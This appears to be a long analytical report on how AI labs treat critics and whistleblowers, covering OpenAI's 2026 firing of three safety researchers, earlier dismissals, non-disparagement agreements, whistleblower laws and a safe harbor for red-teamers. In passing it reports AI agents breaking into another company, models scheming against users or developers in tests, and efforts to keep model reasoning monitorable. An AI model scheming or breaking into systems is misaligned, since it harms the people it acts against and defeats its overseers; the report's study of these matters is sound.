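Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. He also said that nobody told him what he had said wrong and that he got nothing in writing. In the letter, the three add that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the work went on, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them as they stood.

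Balesni was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

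Wang says OpenAI fired her for getting into an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

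All three deny being the source for The Information's article. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own work on industry-wide limits. This is plausible, since companies are unlikely to discuss their designs with people they suspect of leaking. But publicity about an unreadable design could also help those who want to stop it. The researchers also mention a rumor inside OpenAI about a memo to the board, which they say the company never raised with them.

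Wang's account should be the easiest to check because, if it is true, OpenAI has timestamped records of two requests to its IT department and a message to the executive. Korbak's and Balesni's cases depend more on judgment, because someone would have to decide whether a particular message to an outsider broke rules that were still changing.

### Contact with outside evaluators

To find out why a lab's agents broke into another company, an evaluator such as METR has to learn things that the lab would normally keep secret. Someone inside the lab has to explain the records and decide, often quickly, how much to reveal. If the lab has no clear rules for this, a manager who approves of the conversation may later see it as a breach.

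On September 12, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which would make such contact more common. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors could see. They asked the company to keep Altman's promise, avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

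OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. In an internal memo sent on October 7, the day before the researchers went public, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company did not fire people for raising concerns. But news reports of OpenAI's response mention no new rules on outside contact, and a company gives up little by agreeing in general with a request for clear rules.

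An outside researcher who talks to friends at OpenAI may now worry that she could harm them. Greenblatt's private messages became evidence in an investigation that ended with three people losing their jobs. If she publicly criticizes the company while messaging a friend there, the company may wonder where she got her information, and her friend may have to hand over a phone. She might therefore keep quiet even if she doesn't want to work at a lab and has nothing to fear for herself.

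She might also lose information. Many outsiders depend on lab staff to tell them whether a criticism is fair or based on a misunderstanding. If staff become too nervous to answer, outsiders will make more mistakes and be easier to dismiss as careless.

METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. This could be a case of a critic holding back, since METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its work. But METR was also a party to the disputed conversations, which would be an ordinary reason not to discuss them with a reporter.

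### The petition

Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff petition of July 2026, made the term popular. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition, which would be about a third of all signatories.

At least 391 of those 394 people, or more than 99%, were not fired on October 1. So OpenAI doesn't fire everyone who publicly calls for a slowdown, which is useful to know for a researcher who thinks a single signature would end her career at a lab. But we can't infer much from this number about why OpenAI fired these three.

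Signing was fairly safe, since even OpenAI's chief scientist did it, but the three researchers had also done riskier things. According to the Wall Street Journal, they had campaigned inside the company to keep its models' workings open to outside scrutiny, and two of them regularly dealt with outsiders. The right comparison is therefore with other employees who did the same, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were. Firing two or three of them would be alarming if there were six, but much less worrying if there were a hundred.

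The petition for a slowdown could also wrongly suggest that OpenAI targeted people who signed it. Suppose that all three had signed. If OpenAI had 4,000 employees and picked three at random, the chance that all three would be signatories is (394/4,000)^3, or about one in a thousand, which might look like evidence of targeting. But the three came from the safety teams, where support for the petition was probably much higher. If 90% of the safety staff signed, almost any safety researcher OpenAI fired, for any reason, would be a signatory, and the chance that three people picked at random from those teams had all signed would be 0.9^3, or 73%.

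Other employees had criticized the company's leaders more directly and gotten results. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly attacked. Employees also say they helped push the company away from resisting regulation. These examples suggest that OpenAI doesn't punish all dissent, although the dissenters may have been people it needed to keep.

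The three researchers write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They know these colleagues well, but they are also in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could confirm their claim. Still, if employees can't tell which conversation got Korbak fired, they may avoid all such conversations, including ones the company wouldn't object to.

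### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

The best-known earlier case began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led an AI ethics team there, worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others on a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the energy these models use, prejudice in training data too large for anyone to inspect, and readers mistaking fluent text for understanding. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

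That November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She replied that she would remove her name if managers met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper, and would otherwise agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, harshly criticizing Google's record on diversity. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, because parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

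Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru and her coauthors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks. He also said that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters at Google replied that nearly half of all papers were submitted for the same review with a day's notice or less. If they were right, Google was holding her to a deadline that it let many others miss, which suggests that the deadline wasn't the real problem. Dean's complaint about the missing research could still have been sincere.

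Gebru's case is less clear than a plain dismissal because she herself had raised the possibility of leaving. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologized to employees because her departure had led some of them to question their place at the company. He didn't say it was wrong to let her go.

Mitchell publicly defended Gebru and criticized Google's treatment of her. In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of her account, saying its systems had detected the transfer of thousands of files to outside accounts. According to news reports at the time, she had been using a program to search her own messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google fired her in February, citing several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns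 about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

Google's explanation in Mitchell's case was much more specific than OpenAI's in 2026. Google also said that an automatic system, not a manager, had first flagged her account. If that is true, it is less likely that someone went looking for an excuse to dismiss her. But if the reports about her search were correct, she broke the rules while collecting evidence for her criticism, so the violation can't be fully separated from the criticism. Google would have objected to what she did whether it wanted only to protect its files or to be rid of a critic.

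### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner was on a team studying how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Silicon UK noted that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it wasn't clear what information the two had allegedly leaked.

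Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers, which he described as normal practice at the time, after checking it for anything sensitive. He said he had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's protection against foreign spies was inadequate, and had sent it to some board members after a serious security incident. By his account, OpenAI formally warned him over this and later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again.

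OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. If his account of the conversation is accurate, it would be unusually direct evidence that a complaint made his punishment worse. But he is the only person who has publicly described the conversation that way.

The headline about an "ally of Sutskever" suggests another possible reason. Ilya Sutskever had voted to fire Altman five months earlier, and after such a fight managers may distrust someone because of whose side he was on. Izmailov isn't known to have written a similar memo, so his case might have helped to test these explanations. If both men had shared the same kind of material, OpenAI could cite Izmailov's firing as evidence that it fired people for leaks whether or not they had complained. But nobody can make that comparison without knowing what he allegedly did.

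### A safety executive in 2026

Another dismissal at OpenAI became public in early 2026. The radio station KFGO, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

This case involves a dismissed employee rather than an outside researcher, and there was no leak. A ban on discrimination also protects other employees, so a company that received a complaint would have had to investigate it regardless of the dismissed employee's opinion of the product. Judging the dismissal requires knowing when the colleague complained and whether the dismissed employee had already objected to the plan.

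### Separating a violation from a punishment

In all of these cases, the employee had been in a dispute with the company over safety, ethics or security, and the company says the employee broke a rule or behaved badly. The dispute and the alleged misconduct may both have contributed to the dismissal, because a company that is annoyed with someone may look harder for violations. Commentators tend to pick one as the true reason.

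Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of them are outspoken critics, and one in five people in either group has at some point shared something they shouldn't have. (These numbers are invented.) If the security team checks only the phones of 50 critics, it will find about ten violations. The lab could then truthfully say that it fired ten people for breaking its rules, even though about 180 employees who weren't critics had done the same and kept their jobs.

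The security team may have had an innocent reason to start with the critics. Someone looking for the source of an article about unreadable reasoning would naturally begin with people who knew about the design and cared about the subject, and at OpenAI those would have included researchers who were worried about it. So even proof that the company investigated critics first would not show that it wanted to punish them.

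OpenAI's records could settle much of this. The written policy in force on the day of each conversation would show whether Korbak or Balesni broke a clear rule, and their messages to their managers would show whether anyone had approved what they did. A list of everyone whose phone the security team asked to see, with the reasons, would show how the team chose them. Past disciplinary decisions would show how OpenAI treated employees who made similar mistakes but had never complained.

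Messages between the managers who made the decision would reveal the most about their reasons, especially messages sent before the alleged violation came to light. If a manager had written in August that Balesni's campaign had become a nuisance, the company would have trouble explaining that message away in October. Companies rarely publish such messages, and whistleblower law and exit contracts partly determine whether a fired employee can obtain or discuss them.

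On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of three employees they called apparent whistleblowers. As Constantin reports, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offense. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13, but OpenAI was free not to answer because the letter was not a subpoena.

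The lawmakers also brought up two OpenAI employees who, months before the Hugging Face break-in, had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Those two employees' later careers would be a useful comparison, because the break-in suggests they were right and, as far as anyone has reported, they warned only their bosses.

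## What contracts and laws reveal

Contracts specify in writing what a person may not say and the penalty for saying it, so interpreting them takes less guesswork about managers' motives than judging why OpenAI fired three researchers or subpoenaed its critics. OpenAI's terms for departing employees became public in May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, saw the document that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It included a *non-disparagement agreement*, which forbade them to criticize the company. According to her article, as quoted in Willison (2024), the ban lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then criticized OpenAI, could lose all their *vested equity*, shares they had already earned that were likely worth millions of dollars.

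*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (aysja, 2024) reports that OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017. The company also threatened to make the shares unsellable, which could hurt almost as much as losing them because OpenAI is privately held and its shareholders can't just sell on a stock exchange.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). If he was certain that OpenAI would take the shares, he valued his freedom to speak at least that much. If he thought there was an even chance, his expected loss was about half that.

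Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman also said he had been unaware of the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the post, in which he called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embrassed running openai". Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew how the company was using that power, because a chief executive may not closely read everything he signs.

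If Altman was right that nobody lost shares, OpenAI never imposed the penalty it threatened. These employees still had good reason to fear it, because they had read it in a contract, while outside researchers mostly guess how a lab would react to criticism. The secrecy could also have led outsiders to mistake a former employee's silence for approval.

### The release

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would no longer enforce the non-disparagement clauses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this freed "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI made an exception for agreements in which both sides promised not to disparage each other. Forum commenters guessed that these mainly involved people who had left to found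 Anthropic.

*OpenAI Fallout* suggests that some prominent safety researchers may never have received the message, and points out that anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so. One commenter had not heard of anyone OpenAI had failed to release.

The release allows a rough before-and-after test. If the contracts were the main reason former staff stayed quiet, many should have begun to criticize OpenAI after it.

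Some did speak. Jacob Hilton, who had left in 2023, said the day after the release that he had signed the agreement only to keep his equity. He also said he hadn't intended to criticize OpenAI at the time. His case shows that a clause can bind someone without suppressing any particular criticism. Twelve days after the release, he and four other former OpenAI employees put their names to an open letter about the industry's secrecy. Kokotajlo was one of the five, but he had never accepted the agreement, so the release can't explain why he spoke.

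Most former employees said nothing in public, even about whether they were bound by non-disparagement agreements. In a post, Aysja tried to get those who now worked in AI policy and safety to say whether they were. A few people had already done so, including Cullen O'Keefe, who said he had no such obligation to OpenAI, as *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* notes. One commenter was surprised that people who evaluate AI models or advise on policy weren't quick to clarify this, since a secret promise never to criticize OpenAI would seem to disqualify them. Another thought that most people just avoid making public statements.

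The small response suggests that the clause wasn't the only thing keeping people quiet. Many former employees still owned OpenAI shares, and bad publicity could lower their value. They also still had to keep the company's secrets, and it is hard to criticize a lab's conduct in detail without revealing any. They might have had friends there or a new job that depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and many presumably thought well of the company.

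The timing also makes it hard to attribute the later criticism to the release. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on controlling very advanced AI, had resigned that month, and Leike had publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. Former employees may have been reacting to those events.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on June 4, 2024. Its signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies themselves, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to

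- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing such criticism through people's vested equity;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

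Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names. These were the four current OpenAI employees and two of the seven former ones. If six of the 11 OpenAI signatories had been picked at random to be anonymous, the chance of including all four current employees would be about 4.5%. This fits the explanation that current employees had jobs to lose, though the numbers are tiny and the signatories may have discussed who would go public. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name.

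It is harder to explain why the two former employees stayed anonymous, since they had already left and OpenAI had promised not to take away their shares. They may have distrusted the promise, wanted another job in the industry, or disliked attention.

Nearly half the signatories were anonymous, about twice the share in the 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which didn't accuse the labs of silencing anyone.

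### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic admitted that summer that it had used non-disparagement agreements too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that they had been a default part of its severance agreements and of some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1 because their routine use conflicted with its mission. Someone who refused a severance agreement would normally give up the severance pay, which was much less than OpenAI employees had stood to lose.

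McCandlish also said that signatories were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Oliver Habryka objected that the agreements he knew of were clear and explicitly forbade people to mention the non-disparagement clause. In *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish replied that Anthropic did not deny offering confidential agreements, and that everyone could now talk about having signed one. He added that the company would still honor its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. Habryka thought this avoided his question.

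In October 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models, to promise that any non-disparagement clause it used would let people raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause existed.

### Company policies in 2026

OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers in 2024. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, promises to protect employees from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith. Since April 2024, staff have been able to report problems anonymously by phone or online at any hour. But OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

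According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy in November 2025 but said it planned to share more soon. It has since published one for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI points out that this policy is incomplete, since Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it hasn't made public. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew describes OpenAI's latest update as following similar steps by Anthropic and thinks the two could pressure other companies.

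These promises improve on a lifelong ban, but the companies interpret them. A policy that protects raising concerns but forbids leaks is of limited use when the two sides disagree about which one happened, as they do over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticizes OpenAI's policy for giving few details about its guarantees and notes that most of the staff work "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason.

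### Whom the law protects

Whistleblower laws give employees protection that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but no single US federal statute covers everyone, and most protections for private-sector workers apply only to reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government.

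The table sets out the three measures most relevant to AI as of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who is covered | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, or breaches of SB 53, to authorities or to certain people inside the company |
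| EU whistleblower rules | They have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff, and job applicants who learn of it while applying | Breaches of the AI Act, to the company or authorities, and in limited circumstances to the public |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, not a law | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, or substantial and specific dangers, to the company, law enforcement, regulators or Congress |

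SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger, defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators also used late amendments to narrow whom the law protects. An earlier version had included contractors and unpaid advisers.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. Policy Soup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. Another draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) from Rep. Obernolte's office, has a section on whistleblowers, but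 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also override state AI laws for three years.

Grassley's bill would make retaliation easier to prove, because an employee would only have to show that a report contributed to the punishment, not that it was the sole reason. An employee who won could get the job back with double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the condition that an employee who reports a danger must also show that the company failed to respond appropriately. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the law didn't protect the employee.

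The bill also leaves out researchers at independent evaluation groups because they don't work for the lab, even though they may test a lab's unreleased model and discover that the lab is reporting only the flattering results. Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect anyone who has access to a system under a written agreement. They also want it to protect public disclosure when other methods have failed or the danger is imminent. Without this change, the bill would not protect even an employee who published a warning.

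Outside researchers who study public models have even less protection. Suppose a doctoral student tests a lab's public chatbot, finds that its safety report left out an awkward result, and publishes her finding. The lab then rejects her job application, its researchers stop citing her papers, and she isn't invited to a workshop that its staff help organize.

SB 53 doesn't protect the researcher because she isn't an employee. The federal bill wouldn't either, since she has never worked for the lab. The European rules cover some job applicants, but she learned of the problem from her own tests, not from an interview. She also published it without first reporting it to anyone. The lab's omission may not even have broken the AI Act.

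Lawmakers could protect a critic who applies for a job, as American law already does for people who apply for federal government jobs. If she were rejected, she would still have trouble proving that her criticism contributed to the decision. A law probably couldn't guarantee her invitations or citations, because researchers have to be free to choose whom they invite and cite, and they may have good reasons to leave someone out.

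### A safe harbor for outside testers

Access to a lab's models is easier to protect, because a company can promise in advance not to withdraw it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed such a promise in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. For example, a tester may try to make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon. The company's terms of service forbid this, so the company can close the tester's account or sue.

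Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did this most often, including to co-author Reid Southen. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't check what led to each suspension. A company might suspend a tester without knowing or caring about any criticism, because testing whether a model gives dangerous answers can look just like trying to get them for harmful use.

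Researchers may become cautious even if the company has no wish to punish them. The paper cites informal discussions in which its authors and their colleagues described testing milder flaws than they otherwise would have and sharing findings only with close contacts. They also had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's access programs. If so, a critic who falls out with friends at a lab could also lose research opportunities. The paper acknowledges that these discussions left out people who did no testing because of the risks.

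The proposal has two parts:

- *A legal safe harbor.* The company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. It can't be the sole judge of what counts as good faith.
- *A technical safe harbor.* The company promises not to suspend such testers. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for them in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

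Longpre and colleagues say the protection would depend on what people did, not on who they claimed to be, so criminals posing as researchers would lose it if they broke the rules. This works better for lawsuits, which come after the event, than for suspensions, which companies use to stop harm while it is happening. Vouching for testers in advance would help with suspensions, but it could favor people with good connections. Even a full safe harbor wouldn't stop a lab from refusing to hire a tester whose findings embarrassed it.

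OpenAI went furthest toward adopting the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its existing legal protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. In March 2024 Anthropic and Meta also offered some protection for security research, but each reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That August, Anthropic began paying invited testers to find ways around its models' safeguards, but this protects only the people it invites. No frontier lab appears to have adopted both parts of the proposal.

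## What became of the critics

The law doesn't stop a lab from rejecting an applicant who criticized it, so outside researchers have to judge that risk largely from the careers of earlier critics. The table covers eighteen people who criticized a named technology company under their own names and became known for it, at least within the field. It lists outsiders first, then former employees, and finally Joshua Achiam, who objected to OpenAI's subpoenas while he worked there. People rarely announce that they are still in the same job, so some of the latest known positions date from 2025 or early 2026.

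| Critic | Criticism | Job then | Latest known job | Loss or gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | 2023: compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavorably with Anthropic's restraint | Georgetown researcher and OpenAI director | Interim head of her Georgetown center | Left OpenAI's board when Altman returned |
| Nathan Calvin | 2025: opposed OpenAI's restructuring and publicized its subpoenas | General counsel of Encode | Same | Severe stress, but free lawyers |
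| Tyler Johnston | 2025: *The OpenAI Files* | Head of the Midas Project | Same | Insurers turned the group down |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | 2024: scored labs on safety | Ran AI Lab Watch | No later job publicly known | Praise from senior safety researchers |
| Joy Buolamwini | 2018–19: audited face-analysis software | MIT graduate student | Head of the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded | A public attack by Amazon; later a successful book |
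| Deborah Raji | 2019: the same audit of Amazon | Researcher at the start of her career | Researcher at Berkeley | The same attack; later work with Google's AI ethics team |
| Gary Marcus | 2024: showed that image generators copy films | Emeritus professor and writer | Same | A large newsletter audience |
| Timnit Gebru | 2020: risks of language models, and Google's record on diversity | Co-leader of Google's AI ethics team | Head of the DAIR Institute, which she founded | Lost her job; raised $3.7 million for the institute |
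| Margaret Mitchell | 2020–21: Google's treatment of Gebru | Co-leader of the same team | Chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face | Lost her job |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2024: OpenAI's secrecy and approach to risk | Had just left OpenAI | Head of the AI Futures Project | Risked nearly $2 million in shares |
| Jan Leike | 2024: OpenAI's neglect of safety | Had just left OpenAI | Alignment research leader at Anthropic | A job at a rival within two weeks |
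| Jacob Hilton | 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements | Alignment Research Center | Head of the center | None reported |
| Miles Brundage | 2024–25: OpenAI's readiness for very advanced AI | Had just left OpenAI | Head of AVERI, an auditing nonprofit he founded | Raised $7.5 million for it |
| Steven Adler | 2025: OpenAI's product safety | Had left OpenAI in 2024 | Independent writer | A newsletter audience |
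| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | October 2026: OpenAI's priorities | OpenAI had just fired them | No new employer publicly known | Lost their jobs before they criticized OpenAI publicly |
| Joshua Achiam | 2025: OpenAI's subpoenas | Head of mission alignment at OpenAI | Chief futurist at OpenAI | A new title, but OpenAI dissolved his team |

The list leaves out anyone who criticized a lab anonymously, published one essay that nobody noticed, or gave up and left the field. It includes nobody who criticized a Chinese lab or whose main target was Google DeepMind. Buolamwini, Raji and Marcus are outsiders, but their listed work was mainly about companies other than frontier labs. Marcus's article did also cover OpenAI's image generator.

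Only Leike and Achiam are known to work at a frontier lab now. None of the seven outsiders appears to have applied to one, so their careers don't show whether a lab would have refused them.

A week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni publicly accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public accusation therefore can't have caused the firings, though things they said inside the company might have.

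In February 2026, four months after Achiam wrote that his objection to the subpoenas might put his career at risk, OpenAI dissolved his small team and made him chief futurist. The company described this as routine reorganization. The change could have been a promotion, a way of sidelining him, or unrelated to his objection.

### Critics whom labs hired

Jan Leike wrote on May 17, 2024, that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. On May 28, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic.

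Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic shows that criticizing one lab needn't rule out a job at its rival. Anthropic gained a well-known researcher, and the publicity about his reasons for leaving OpenAI probably did Anthropic no harm. But Leike didn't ask OpenAI for his job back, so we don't know how it would have treated him.

Raji's experience was similar. After her audit of Amazon's software, she worked with Google's AI ethics team and published a paper with several of its members in 2020. Gebru, who had co-written the earlier face-analysis audit, led the team with Mitchell, so Raji was working with people who already agreed with her.

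If only the lab she criticized holds it against her, a critic loses less than she may fear. Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of an offer from each of three labs, and the three decide independently. Her chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If one lab rules her out, it falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. In practice the decisions aren't independent, because labs look for the same qualities and may consult the same referees. Having other labs to apply to would also help her little if her essay criticized all three.

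Balesni is the closest known example of an outsider hired by a lab he had embarrassed. In December 2024, he and his colleagues at Apollo Research reported that several leading models, including OpenAI's o1, sometimes schemed against their users or developers in tests. OpenAI later hired him. But the report was about the models' behavior rather than the company's, and OpenAI had given Apollo early access to o1 for testing. The company may not have regarded the results as criticism.

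At least one person Anthropic hired has publicly doubted that it should be developing AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced in November 2025 that he was moving to Anthropic. In the same essay, he wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any company, including Anthropic, develop this technology with current knowledge. He already had the job when he published the essay, and he was well known, so his case is better evidence of what Anthropic tolerates in a new employee than of how it treats a stranger's application.

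The most informative case would be a little-known researcher who published a harsh essay about a lab and then applied for a job there. Nobody seems to have documented such a case, whether or not the lab hired the researcher.

### What employers say about hiring critics

People who hire at frontier labs don't appear to have said publicly how they treat applicants who have criticized the labs. The most explicit statement by anyone who runs an AI organization is from Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who leads the AI project SingularityNET, which is not a frontier lab. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, published on September 15, 2026, Goertzel (2026) praised the technical skill of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. If he needed someone for that kind of work, Goertzel wrote, "I'd probably hire him – well if he wasn't a doomer, I mean".

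A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Goertzel was half joking, and he objected to Coxon's beliefs rather than to their publication. But the difference may not matter much to an applicant. An employer who wants colleagues with a similar outlook can't easily tell what applicants think privately, but it can read their essays. A lab could honestly say that it doesn't penalize criticism and still reject a critic because she seems unlikely to share its aims.

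If a lab did promise to treat critics fairly, the promise would be weak evidence that it does. Rejected applicants would have trouble checking it, so it wouldn't be a costly signal in the sense used in Toner's paper. Someone other than the person who made the promise may read the applications. And a manager who sincerely welcomes "good" criticism still decides which criticism is good.

A lab could make its promise more credible by letting an outsider compare how it treated critics and other applicants with similar interview scores.

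### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped, and he didn't think private companies should make that decision alone.

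The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners later. Curi's description of his posts as an attack on Anthropic's safety practices therefore needs some qualification. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

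Coxon also gave up shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of when employees start to own their stock. He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. A commentary in *Fortune* (2026) argued that this protected him from the accusation that he was frightening people for profit.

It protects him only in part, because he still had equity in OpenAI. Those shares could rise if his warnings convinced investors that AI was about to become enormously powerful, or fall if the warnings led to strict regulation. The loss of his Anthropic shares also wasn't a penalty for criticism, since anyone who resigned after four months would have lost them.

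Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him publicly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

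Both men endorsed Coxon's account of the danger, but not necessarily everything else he had written. Hubinger said Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was acting irresponsibly. Agreeing about the danger was also fairly safe, since Dario Amodei had himself put the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

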